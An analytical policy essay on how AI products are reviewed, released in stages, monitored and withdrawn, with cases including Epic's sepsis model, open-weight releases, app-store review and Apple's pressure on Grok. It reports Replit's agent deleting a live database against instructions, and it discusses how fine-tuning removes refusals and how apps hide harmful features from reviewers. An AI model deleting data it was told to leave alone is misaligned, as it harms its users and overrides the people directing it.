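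EU law gives hosting sites little reason to do this. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the largest software-sharing site, reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. Gorwa and Veale find that the AI Act treats these sites as neither developers nor users of AI, although regulators can order them to take models down.

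Stores of customised assistants are closer to app stores. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, it said it would use human and automated review, and let users report assistants that broke its rules. Makers of these assistants write instructions, upload files and connect outside services, but they don't change the model's weights. Because OpenAI runs both the store and the model, it can see each edit to the instructions. Apple can't see such edits when a chatbot runs on somebody else's server.

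That advantage did not make the review very effective. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, used automated tests on 782 assistants from the store and found signs of rule-breaking in 58.7% of them. The researchers chose romantic, cybersecurity and academic assistants because they expected trouble there, so the rate for the whole store may be much lower. Most of the problems came from the underlying model rather than the customisation. In such cases, removing one assistant achieves little, and OpenAI would do better to fix the model they all share.

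### Weights that anyone can download

Nobody can enforce a release gate on a copy of a model on someone's own computer. Anyone who downloaded GPT-4chan before Hugging Face blocked it could keep using it or train it further. An honest hospital can use a hash to check that it has the approved weights, but a dishonest user will skip the check. The developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, even if it discovers a serious danger the next day.

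A gatekeeper can therefore be sure of stopping an open model only before its original release, so the review has to consider what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tried this before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned model was at most slightly more capable than open models from other companies.

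This test is sensible, and a gatekeeper should require one like it for any powerful open model. But testers can try only the training methods they know, and the weights will still be available when somebody invents a better one. Comparing each release with the open models already available also lets danger build up from one release to the next, as it does when a company compares each update only with the one before. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent that. Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, the reviewer should ignore them when judging an open model and ask whether it would be acceptable to release without any safety training.

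The other reply is to put duties on the companies that deploy open models. Article 25 applies to a company that turns an open model into a hiring tool just as it does to one that rents a closed model. But the first company may get less help. According to the Commission's FAQ, developers of open models without systemic risk may be exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on them. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. Open-source suppliers are exempt from this requirement, but not if they supply general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

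Even so, these duties can work for hospitals, banks and software firms, which regulators can find and which have customers to lose. They do nothing about someone who fine-tunes a model at home to write more convincing scams. Only criminal law applies to that person, and it is usually enforced after someone has lost money.

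## Checking the model where it will be used

A hospital that runs the approved weights unchanged avoids the problems of fine-tuning, but the model may still not perform as well as it did in the tests, because the hospital's patients, equipment and working habits may differ. The best-documented example is a program that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it thoroughly.

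### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic medical records to American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

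In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an AUC of only 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold, the program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all cases) whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

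According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital must set its own. Hospitals do need to choose a threshold, but Michigan's choice doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases.

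Singh gave a better explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a doctor intervened. The program had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem on 77,582 stays at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped at the onset of sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating it.

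So much of the gap came from how Epic measured success, which a central reviewer could have found by reading Epic's definitions. But the setting also mattered. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found the program did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic had begun work on a replacement before the 2021 study came out. It released the new version, which used an international definition of sepsis, in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. However,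 the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis, so false alarms were still common.

All four health systems had fine-tuned the new version on data from their own past patients, so the study can't show how well it works without local fine-tuning. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

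### How a new setting changes the results

A program can recognise a disease equally well everywhere and still give much less useful alarms in some places. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A specialist clinic uses it on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and a family doctor then uses it on patients of whom 1% do. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients in each place.

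| | Specialist clinic (10% have the disease) | Family doctor (1% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. For a disease rate $p$, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

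At the clinic, half the alarms are correct, but the family doctor has to follow up 12 alarms to find one patient with the disease. A gatekeeper can calculate these figures without new tests if the company states the disease rate in the setting where it wants to sell the product.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change. Sicker patients are harder to sort, as the nine-hospital comparison suggests, and scanners from different manufacturers produce different images. Working habits also matter. Epic's new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that first hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory, so the program could not have warned anyone about these cases.

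*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep-learning models performed worse on data from elsewhere, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a single hospital may contain several settings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the measurements examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Part of that difference may be due to the number of patients in each department, because associations are harder to detect in small groups.

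### One central approval or many local tests

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) argue in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that an authoritative body should do much of the testing once. They point out that hospitals can rely on a state licence instead of examining every new doctor's competence from scratch. No agency provides an equivalent for AI, and the FDA has concentrated its enforcement on products that work without a physician's involvement. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these can't afford the specialists needed to test a product.

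A small hospital may also have too few patients to measure a program's sensitivity precisely. If it treats 80 people with sepsis in a year and the program catches 48 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could easily be from 49% to 71%.

The case for local testing is that a central approval can't establish that Michigan should use 14 and Emory should use 37. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system test the Epic program on its own patients. Test results also go out of date as patients and treatments change, and *From bedside to bench* concludes that no tool can be considered "fully validated".

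A hospital that gets poor results may want to adapt the model to its own patients. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that this can make care unequal. One hospital's copy may keep improving while another's stagnates, leaving the second hospital's patients with what is in effect an obsolete product. Doctors who work at both hospitals may also struggle to judge how far to trust each copy.

Giving everyone the same version also has drawbacks. A model that has to work everywhere may be mediocre in many places, or work best for the largest group of patients and worse for minorities. Hatherley and Sparrow discuss federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train one model without pooling their patients' records. This would keep the copies identical, but it requires computing equipment that many hospitals can't afford, and it doesn't remove the conflict between patients who would do better with different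 models.

It seems best to allow local versions but require each to reach a minimum performance. Some hospitals would still have better versions than others, but that is easier to accept if no version is dangerous. The central gatekeeper could test the product at several very different hospitals, publish the results for each, and supply a standard local test. Each hospital would then run a shadow deployment for a few weeks and use the results to choose a threshold. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar hospitals nearby.

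In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include technology companies, has proposed that private laboratories do the central testing. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes this approach. The concern is that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the dominant suppliers.

### What hospitals do now

In 2025 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance recommending that hospitals test AI tools locally. Hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation, and CHAI says each organisation may interpret local validation flexibly. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly, but it does not certify individual AI products, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

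Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on their own data, and 71% had checked all or most of them. Fewer hospitals, 57%, had checked all or most of their models for bias. Among hospitals in larger systems, 76% had apparently checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

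These figures may be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and a hospital that answered yes might have run a careful study or looked at a few dozen records. The survey also covered programs that produce a score or a category, which are relatively easy to check. In 2025, 77% of hospitals reported using generative AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About a third used it for discharge summaries, and about a third offered patients a chatbot.

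### New users, longer conversations and more tools

A chatbot's setting includes its users. A pharmacist will probably notice if a chatbot gives a slightly wrong dose, but a parent may measure it out. Users also affect the answers by leaving out information. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the language models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Newer models may ask better questions, but a hospital still can't assume that a chatbot tested by doctors will work as well for patients.

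A product can drift outside its approved use during a long conversation without anyone deciding that it should, like the chatbot in the earlier example that goes from explaining angina to telling the user to skip a tablet. If each message has a 0.2% chance of producing an instruction the product shouldn't give, the chance is about 0.6% over three messages but almost 10% over 50. The risk per message may also rise as the conversation continues. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A gatekeeper should therefore test conversations as long as the longest that users commonly have.

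Giving an agent a new permission can matter more than giving it a new model. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live company database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The same mistake in a test copy would have done little harm. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which limits the damage from any model, including later ones that nobody has reviewed.

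### Which settings a gatekeeper can name in advance

A gatekeeper can usefully name a setting only if someone can tell whether the product is being used in it. A hospital knows which department is using a product, whether the user has signed in as a nurse, which tools an agent can use, and whether a clinician reads the output before anyone acts on it. The software can detect the language of a conversation and count the messages. But nobody can reliably detect that a user is pregnant or asking on behalf of a child if the user doesn't say so.

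The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five kinds of user, six departments, four sets of tools and three languages make 360 settings. No gatekeeper will test them all, but it can test the common ones and those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as when an agent can order drugs at night with few doctors present. The safest rule is that the approval doesn't cover any other setting until the company has tested it, and the gatekeeper then has to enforce that limit.

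### Restrictions on use, and what happens when people ignore them

The most direct restriction is to approve a product only for stated uses. Some programs look for blocked arteries in brain scans and send alerts so that specialists see those patients sooner. The FDA authorised these programs to prioritise patients, not to diagnose them. In April 2022 it warned that doctors might not know about this limit. A doctor who assumes that no alert means a clear scan could miss a stroke. Showing the limit on the screen beside every result would probably help more than printing it in a manual.

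A gatekeeper can also require separate permission for high-risk uses, as medical regulators do. This fails if a company doesn't apply. In 2023 a blood pressure app on Google Play began offering an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. The app wasn't authorised as a medical device in the United States or the EU, but people downloaded it an estimated five million times. When researchers described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and didn't mention a blood clot in the lungs. An app store could have stopped this by requiring proof of authorisation for every app that offers a diagnosis.

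Age ratings restrict who uses a product, but they often depend on users being truthful about their age. A 2022 study for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were listed as adults because they had signed up with a false date of birth. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but adults have to provide them too. Parental controls on the phone avoid this, but they only work if parents turn them on.

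AI developers also publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with their models. In January 2024, a company used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, although OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning. OpenAI suspended the company's account after the *Washington Post* reported on the bot. Suspending the account would not have stopped the bot if it had run on downloaded weights.

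Finally, a gatekeeper can require deployers to follow the maker's instructions, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face recognition software wrongly matched his old driving licence photo to a shop's security video. The match report said in capital letters that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives relied on it anyway, adding only an identification by a security contractor who had not seen the theft. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone because of a face recognition match, or a photo line-up based on one, without other evidence. An outside body could check whether they comply by comparing arrest files with the software's search records, but an instruction printed on a report doesn't by itself make such a check possible.

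## Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

Even careful reviewers miss some faults. These faults will harm fewer people if the company releases an update to a small group first, someone collects reports of harm, and the company can withdraw the update quickly.

### Starting with a few users

Apple lets developers spread an update over seven days. According to Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, 1% of users with automatic updates turned on get it on the first day, and the share rises daily to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Apple picks these users at random and doesn't tell them they are taking part. The developer can pause the release as often as it likes, for up to 30 days in total.

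Anyone can get the update early by downloading it manually, but few people do. Apple reports about 46.6 billion automatic updates a week in 2025, compared with 0.7 billion manual ones. Developers need to be more careful when taking a faulty app off sale, because this ends the phased release. If they put the same version back, everyone can get it immediately.

Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes a system in which the developer chooses the percentage of users who receive an update, can limit the release to certain countries, and has to raise the percentage by hand. This is a better default for AI products than Apple's, because an update that nobody is monitoring doesn't spread to a larger share of users.

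Both schemes are optional and cover only updates, so they don't protect an app's first version. Developers can instead offer a trial version to volunteers, for example through Apple's TestFlight service. Apple checks trial versions too. Its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that it blocked more than 2.5 million submissions from TestFlight in 2025 over fraud or security concerns.

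The stores can stage only the app file. When the model runs on a server, its operator has to stage the change, and AI companies often do. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic offered Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, to 1,000 subscribers before expanding access. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, to look for misuse before releasing a more capable one.

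Who gets the product first also matters. People who pay for an expensive subscription and volunteer for a trial probably understand the product better than later users will, so they may run into fewer problems. A random sample of users gives a fairer picture of ordinary use, but a trusted group is safer if the main worry is misuse.

### What a small stage can reveal

Suppose an update to a health assistant seriously harms one user in 10,000. If $p$ is the rate of harm and $n$ the number of users in a stage, the chance that the stage includes at least one case is

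$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

This is about 10% for a stage of 1,000 users and 95% for a stage of 30,000. The table applies Apple's schedule to a small app and a large one.

| Day | Share of users | App with 20,000 users | App with 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The large app will almost certainly have a case by the third day, when 95% of its users still have the old version, but the small app may well have none before everyone has the update. A gatekeeper should therefore define stages by the number of users as well as the percentage.

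These figures hold only if harm appears at once and somebody reports it. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, a stage of 30,000 users has about a 26% chance of producing a report, and it takes about 300,000 users to reach 95%. Some harms also take longer than a week to appear. If the assistant wrongly tells a user to halve a blood pressure tablet, the user might have a stroke months later.

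Harms that also happen without the product are even harder to detect. If one user in 1,000 goes to hospital in a typical month, and the update adds one more for every 10,000 users, detecting the increase would take about 1.6 million users per version, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. Staged release is therefore good at catching crashes and frequent, obvious mistakes, but it can't replace a clinical study.

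The company should decide in advance what will stop the release. Suppose 30,000 users of the old version normally send three complaints a week. Halting an update at eight complaints would stop about 1% of harmless updates but miss about a third of updates that triple the complaint rate. Halting at six would stop about 8% of the harmless updates and miss about 12% of the bad ones. The lower limit seems better, since a pause of a few days usually does little harm.

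### Utah's prescribing pilot

Stages can also depend on the number of cases a product has handled. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the safeguards. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

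If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of at least one mistake is 63% among the first 100 patients and over 99% among the first 500. The physician can stop a mistake among the first 100 before the patient gets the prescription. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is only about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. The weekly sample adds little for mistakes this rare, because a physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would see about one a year.

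These numbers are reasonable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but they would be far too small for blood thinners. A gatekeeper that copies the scheme should also restart the count whenever the company changes the model. Otherwise a new version could go straight to weekly sampling based on its predecessor's 500 patients.

### Reports of harm from medical devices

Once a medical device is in general use, the FDA relies heavily on reports of adverse events, which include injuries, deaths and malfunctions. It publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and doctors and patients may also report them. The agency can learn from these reports about failures that nobody had thought to test for.

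Adverse event reports can't show how often a device fails. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) collected 8,617 MAUDE reports about catheters that pull clots out of blood vessels, including 2,806 about devices that broke or came apart. MAUDE doesn't record how many times doctors used the catheters, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Manufacturers also differ in how readily they report, so the one with the most reports may simply be the most conscientious.

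Many events never reach the database. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Reporting rules are stricter now, but mistakes by AI are especially easy to overlook. If a program misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist agrees with it, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient returns a year later, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the program.

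Until 2019, an FDA programme called Alternative Summary Reporting kept many reported adverse events out of public view, according to Coleman and Pencina's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but Coleman and Pencina note that the agency describes this power as limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

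One proposed voluntary scheme covers AI devices whose outputs may vary and could harm patients. For some of these devices, hospitals would periodically repeat the manufacturer's original tests, at longer and longer intervals if the results stayed stable. For others, hospitals would record errors and other warning signs during daily use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summaries of their results without sharing patients' records, so they could notice a decline too small for any one of them to detect.

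Repeating the original tests takes little effort and would reveal many changes to the product. But a product can keep passing those tests even when the mix of patients it is used on has changed. The longer intervals are also risky when a supplier can replace the underlying model, so the schedule should return to its shortest interval whenever that happens. A voluntary scheme may also attract mainly the manufacturers with the fewest problems to disclose.

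*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out what any AI reporting system has to specify: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. California's SB 53 has since required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these mainly involve catastrophic risks, so a chatbot giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine would not normally count.

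Such a mistake is difficult to report because the chatbot's developer has the conversation but rarely learns what happened to the user, while the hospital that knows what happened may never see the conversation. A gatekeeper could require the chatbot to give users a code for each conversation, which they could pass on to a doctor. The developer would use the code to look up the model version, system prompt and filters that produced the advice. Without those details, investigators may be unable to tell whether the current version has the same fault.

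### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

Despite the name, a recalled medical device often stays where it is. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) defines a recall as a voluntary action by the manufacturer to correct a device that violates FDA law or remove it from the market. For software, the correction may be an update. This matters for AI because an analysis of AI device recalls from 1997 to 2024, cited in *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026), attributed a substantial share to flaws in the software's design.

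Windecker and colleagues examined 903 AI devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation, and a quarter within about eight months. Some of the devices were still new when the researchers collected the data, so the share recalled will probably rise.

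Of the 903 devices, 505 had a reported clinical performance study. Manufacturers had recalled 13 of these (2.6%) and 30 of the other 398 (7.5%). This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because the devices also differed in age, purpose and manufacturer. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* argues that if devices with less testing do turn out to cause more trouble, it would be better to introduce new ones in a controlled way, with extra monitoring, until there is good evidence for wider use.

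A low recall rate can mean that devices are safe or that nobody has noticed the harm. For a product built on a foundation model, 1.2 years is also a long time before a recall, because the company might have changed the model several times by then and the recall could concern a version that nobody still uses.

### Apps that change after approval

Approval doesn't guarantee that an app will stay as the reviewer saw it. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities before their developers altered them to commit financial fraud. The comparable figure for 2024 was over 17,000, according to Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025). Submissions rose by only about 18% between the two years. The 2025 removals were equivalent to 2.7% of the roughly 2.17 million apps in the store.

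These counts can't show what share of altered apps Apple missed. Removals could have risen from 17,000 to 59,000 because the problem got worse, with the number of altered apps more than tripling while Apple kept catching half of them. Or detection could have improved, with 100,000 altered apps in both years and the share Apple caught rising from 17% to 59%. The figures also leave out how long the apps stayed in the store, how many people used them, and changes that did harm without intent to defraud.

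Outsiders can estimate how often harmful apps get through review by testing a sample. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores, and 109 of them could make sexual images of people without their consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. This gives a failure rate for one kind of app, though some of the 109 may already have had this ability when they were reviewed.

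Another way to estimate the total number of altered apps is to compare two independent searches. Suppose Apple finds 300 altered apps, outside researchers find 200, and 60 are on both lists. Apple has found 30% of the apps the researchers found. If it found the same share of all altered apps, there are about 1,000 in total ($300 \times 200 / 60$). The true number will be higher if some apps are hard for both searches to detect.

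Some developers hide their apps' harmful features from reviewers. In November 2026, *Wired* reported on a network of apps that posed as services such as language tutors and workout coaches but contained hidden tools for making sexual deepfakes. After installation, a server controlled whether the user saw the harmless version or the explicit one. One apparent trigger for the explicit version was arriving through an explicit advertisement, so a reviewer who opened the app normally would see nothing wrong. The non-profit AI Forensics linked 444 app records to the network, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*). On 11 September, 27 of them were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store.

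Apple told *Wired* that the nudify apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that developers later replaced the web content the apps displayed (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026). Apple now threatens to expel developers under a new guideline against such apps, but *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) argues that App Review can only police this kind of deception after it happens. On 18 November, three US senators asked Apple and Google about their ability to monitor apps after approval (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026).

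Tsai seems right about the review itself, but a store can make its later checks more realistic. Testers could install apps through the apps' own advertisements, from several countries and on ordinary customers' phones.

### How Apple put pressure on Grok

In early January 2026, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. X limited image generation to paying subscribers, but this did little to calm the controversy, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. Soon afterwards, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, arguing that inaction would undermine the companies' claim that their stores are safer than direct downloads (Senator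 Ron Wyden's *Wyden Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

Apple acted privately and made no public comment. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's letter of 30 January to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that X and Grok violated its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first update as inadequate, then accepted a revised X app but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. After more changes, Apple decided that Grok "had substantially improved" and approved it, according to the extract from the letter in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

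Apple reviews the Grok app, not the model that makes the images, but it could still press xAI to change how Grok responded to iPhone users because it controls access to them. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* credits Apple with instigating the changes, which included limits on editing pictures of real people. xAI was also under pressure from politicians and the press, so it is hard to say how much Apple's threat contributed.

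Rejecting an update did not by itself protect anyone, because the old app stayed on people's phones, connected to the same model. Apple's only real leverage was the threat to remove the app, and even then people could have reached Grok's website through the phone's browser. After the approval, NBC News documented dozens more sexualised images of people who hadn't consented, made over about a month, though there were far fewer than in January. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner against such apps, reports that by December Virginia and Oregon had sued Grok's owner, SpaceX, and that both stores still offered the app that month.

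"Substantially improved" is also too vague for an acceptance criterion. X lists frequent model updates among its safeguards, so Grok may have changed many times since Apple approved it. A gatekeeper in Apple's position should tell the developer the maximum number of test requests the model may fulfill, and repeat the test monthly from ordinary accounts.

### Ways to withdraw a product

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, the company or gatekeeper can respond in several ways. The times in the table are typical, but a badly prepared company could take much longer.

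| Means | Who can order it | Speed | Effect on people who rely on the product | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback on a server | The company running the model | Hours to a day | They keep the product but lose the new version's improvements | Advice already given, and models that customers fine-tuned from the bad version |
| Rollback on users' devices | The developer | Days, as devices install the replacement | The same | Devices that don't update |
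| Switching off a feature | The company, if it built in a switch | Minutes to hours | They lose only that feature | Other ways to get the same result, such as rewording a request |
| Delisting | The store or the developer | Immediate for new downloads | They usually keep the app but may get no more fixes | Installed copies and the website |
| Medical recall | Usually the manufacturer; the FDA in serious cases | Days to months | They may need to install a correction or stop using the device | Copies that a hospital forgot to correct |

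Rollback is fastest when the model runs on a server. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, took about 24 hours. On phones, a developer can halt a staged rollout through Google Play, but users who already have the update keep it. To replace it, the developer must release a fixed version or rebuild the previous one under a higher version number (Google, 2018).

Switching a product off can do more harm than leaving a faulty update in place. Suppose radiologists miss 30 cancers in every 100 without an AI program, 10 with its old version and 15 with a faulty update. Shutting the program down would raise the number of missed cancers from 15 to 30, while returning to the old version would cut it to 10. A gatekeeper should therefore require the company to keep the old version ready to run, and to practise switching back before each release.

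Even a planned replacement can upset people who rely on the old version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

Gatekeepers can also delist developers who did nothing wrong. In 2025 Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6% of the number of appeals. Apple says most of the apps involved were illegal or fraudulent. But Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review whom Tsai quotes, described a notice that closed a developer's account without naming an app, version or date. An AI developer that receives such a notice can't fix the fault. The gatekeeper should identify the version and give examples of the fault, except in fraud cases, where details could help the culprit.

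The FDA has stronger powers than an app store. It can order some recalls, require new labelling and withdraw a product's authorisation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. These powers work well for a device in a hospital, but not for model weights that people have already downloaded.

No form of withdrawal can undo what a product has already done. A rollback doesn't retrieve an email that an agent has sent, a prescribed drug that a patient has taken or an image that strangers have copied. A company releasing an agent should therefore expand its permissions in stages, as well as its number of users. A new version could begin by drafting orders for a person to approve, and be allowed to place them itself only after it has drafted an agreed number correctly.

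## Choosing who reviews and with what powers

Somebody has to review new versions of an AI model, order withdrawals and hear companies' appeals. That could be the developer, a distribution platform such as an app store, government-licensed private auditors, a public agency, or a mix of these. The choice is difficult because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to release it.

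| Gatekeeper | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Power to refuse | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hours to weeks | Knows the model best, but may know little about medicine or banking | None | Complete, over its own products | Customers have none |
| Distribution platform | About a day at Apple | Good at spotting fraud and malware | May compete with the developers it reviews | Strong on its own platform, none elsewhere | Usually to the platform itself |
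| Licensed private auditor | Days to months, depending on the contract | Can hire specialists for each subject | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Can usually only withhold a certificate | To whoever issues the licences |
| Public agency | Months | Strong in established fields, but can't match AI companies' salaries | Independent of developers, less so of politicians | Strongest, if the law provides it | To senior officials, then the courts |
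| Mix | Fast for small changes, slow for big ones | Each body checks what it understands | Depends on who picks the auditors | The agency's | To the agency, then the courts |

Only the developer can test every update on the day its engineers finish it, but it is also the reviewer most likely to overrule its own testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

A public agency doesn't sell AI models, but politicians may want it to do more than check safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's testers new models until American officials had reviewed the models. It justified the request by saying that the companies are American, a reason unrelated to how well either country tests.

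### How many reviewers the job would take

If a developer updates a model every week and each review takes 90 days, the version in use will be about 13 versions ahead of the latest approved one. If users have to wait for approval instead, they will get every improvement three months late. Either way, the gatekeeper will be reviewing many versions at once. The number is

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of new versions per day and $W$ is the length of a review in days. Here, that gives $\frac{1}{7} \times 90 \approx 13$ versions of one model. For one model from each of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, it would be about 116.

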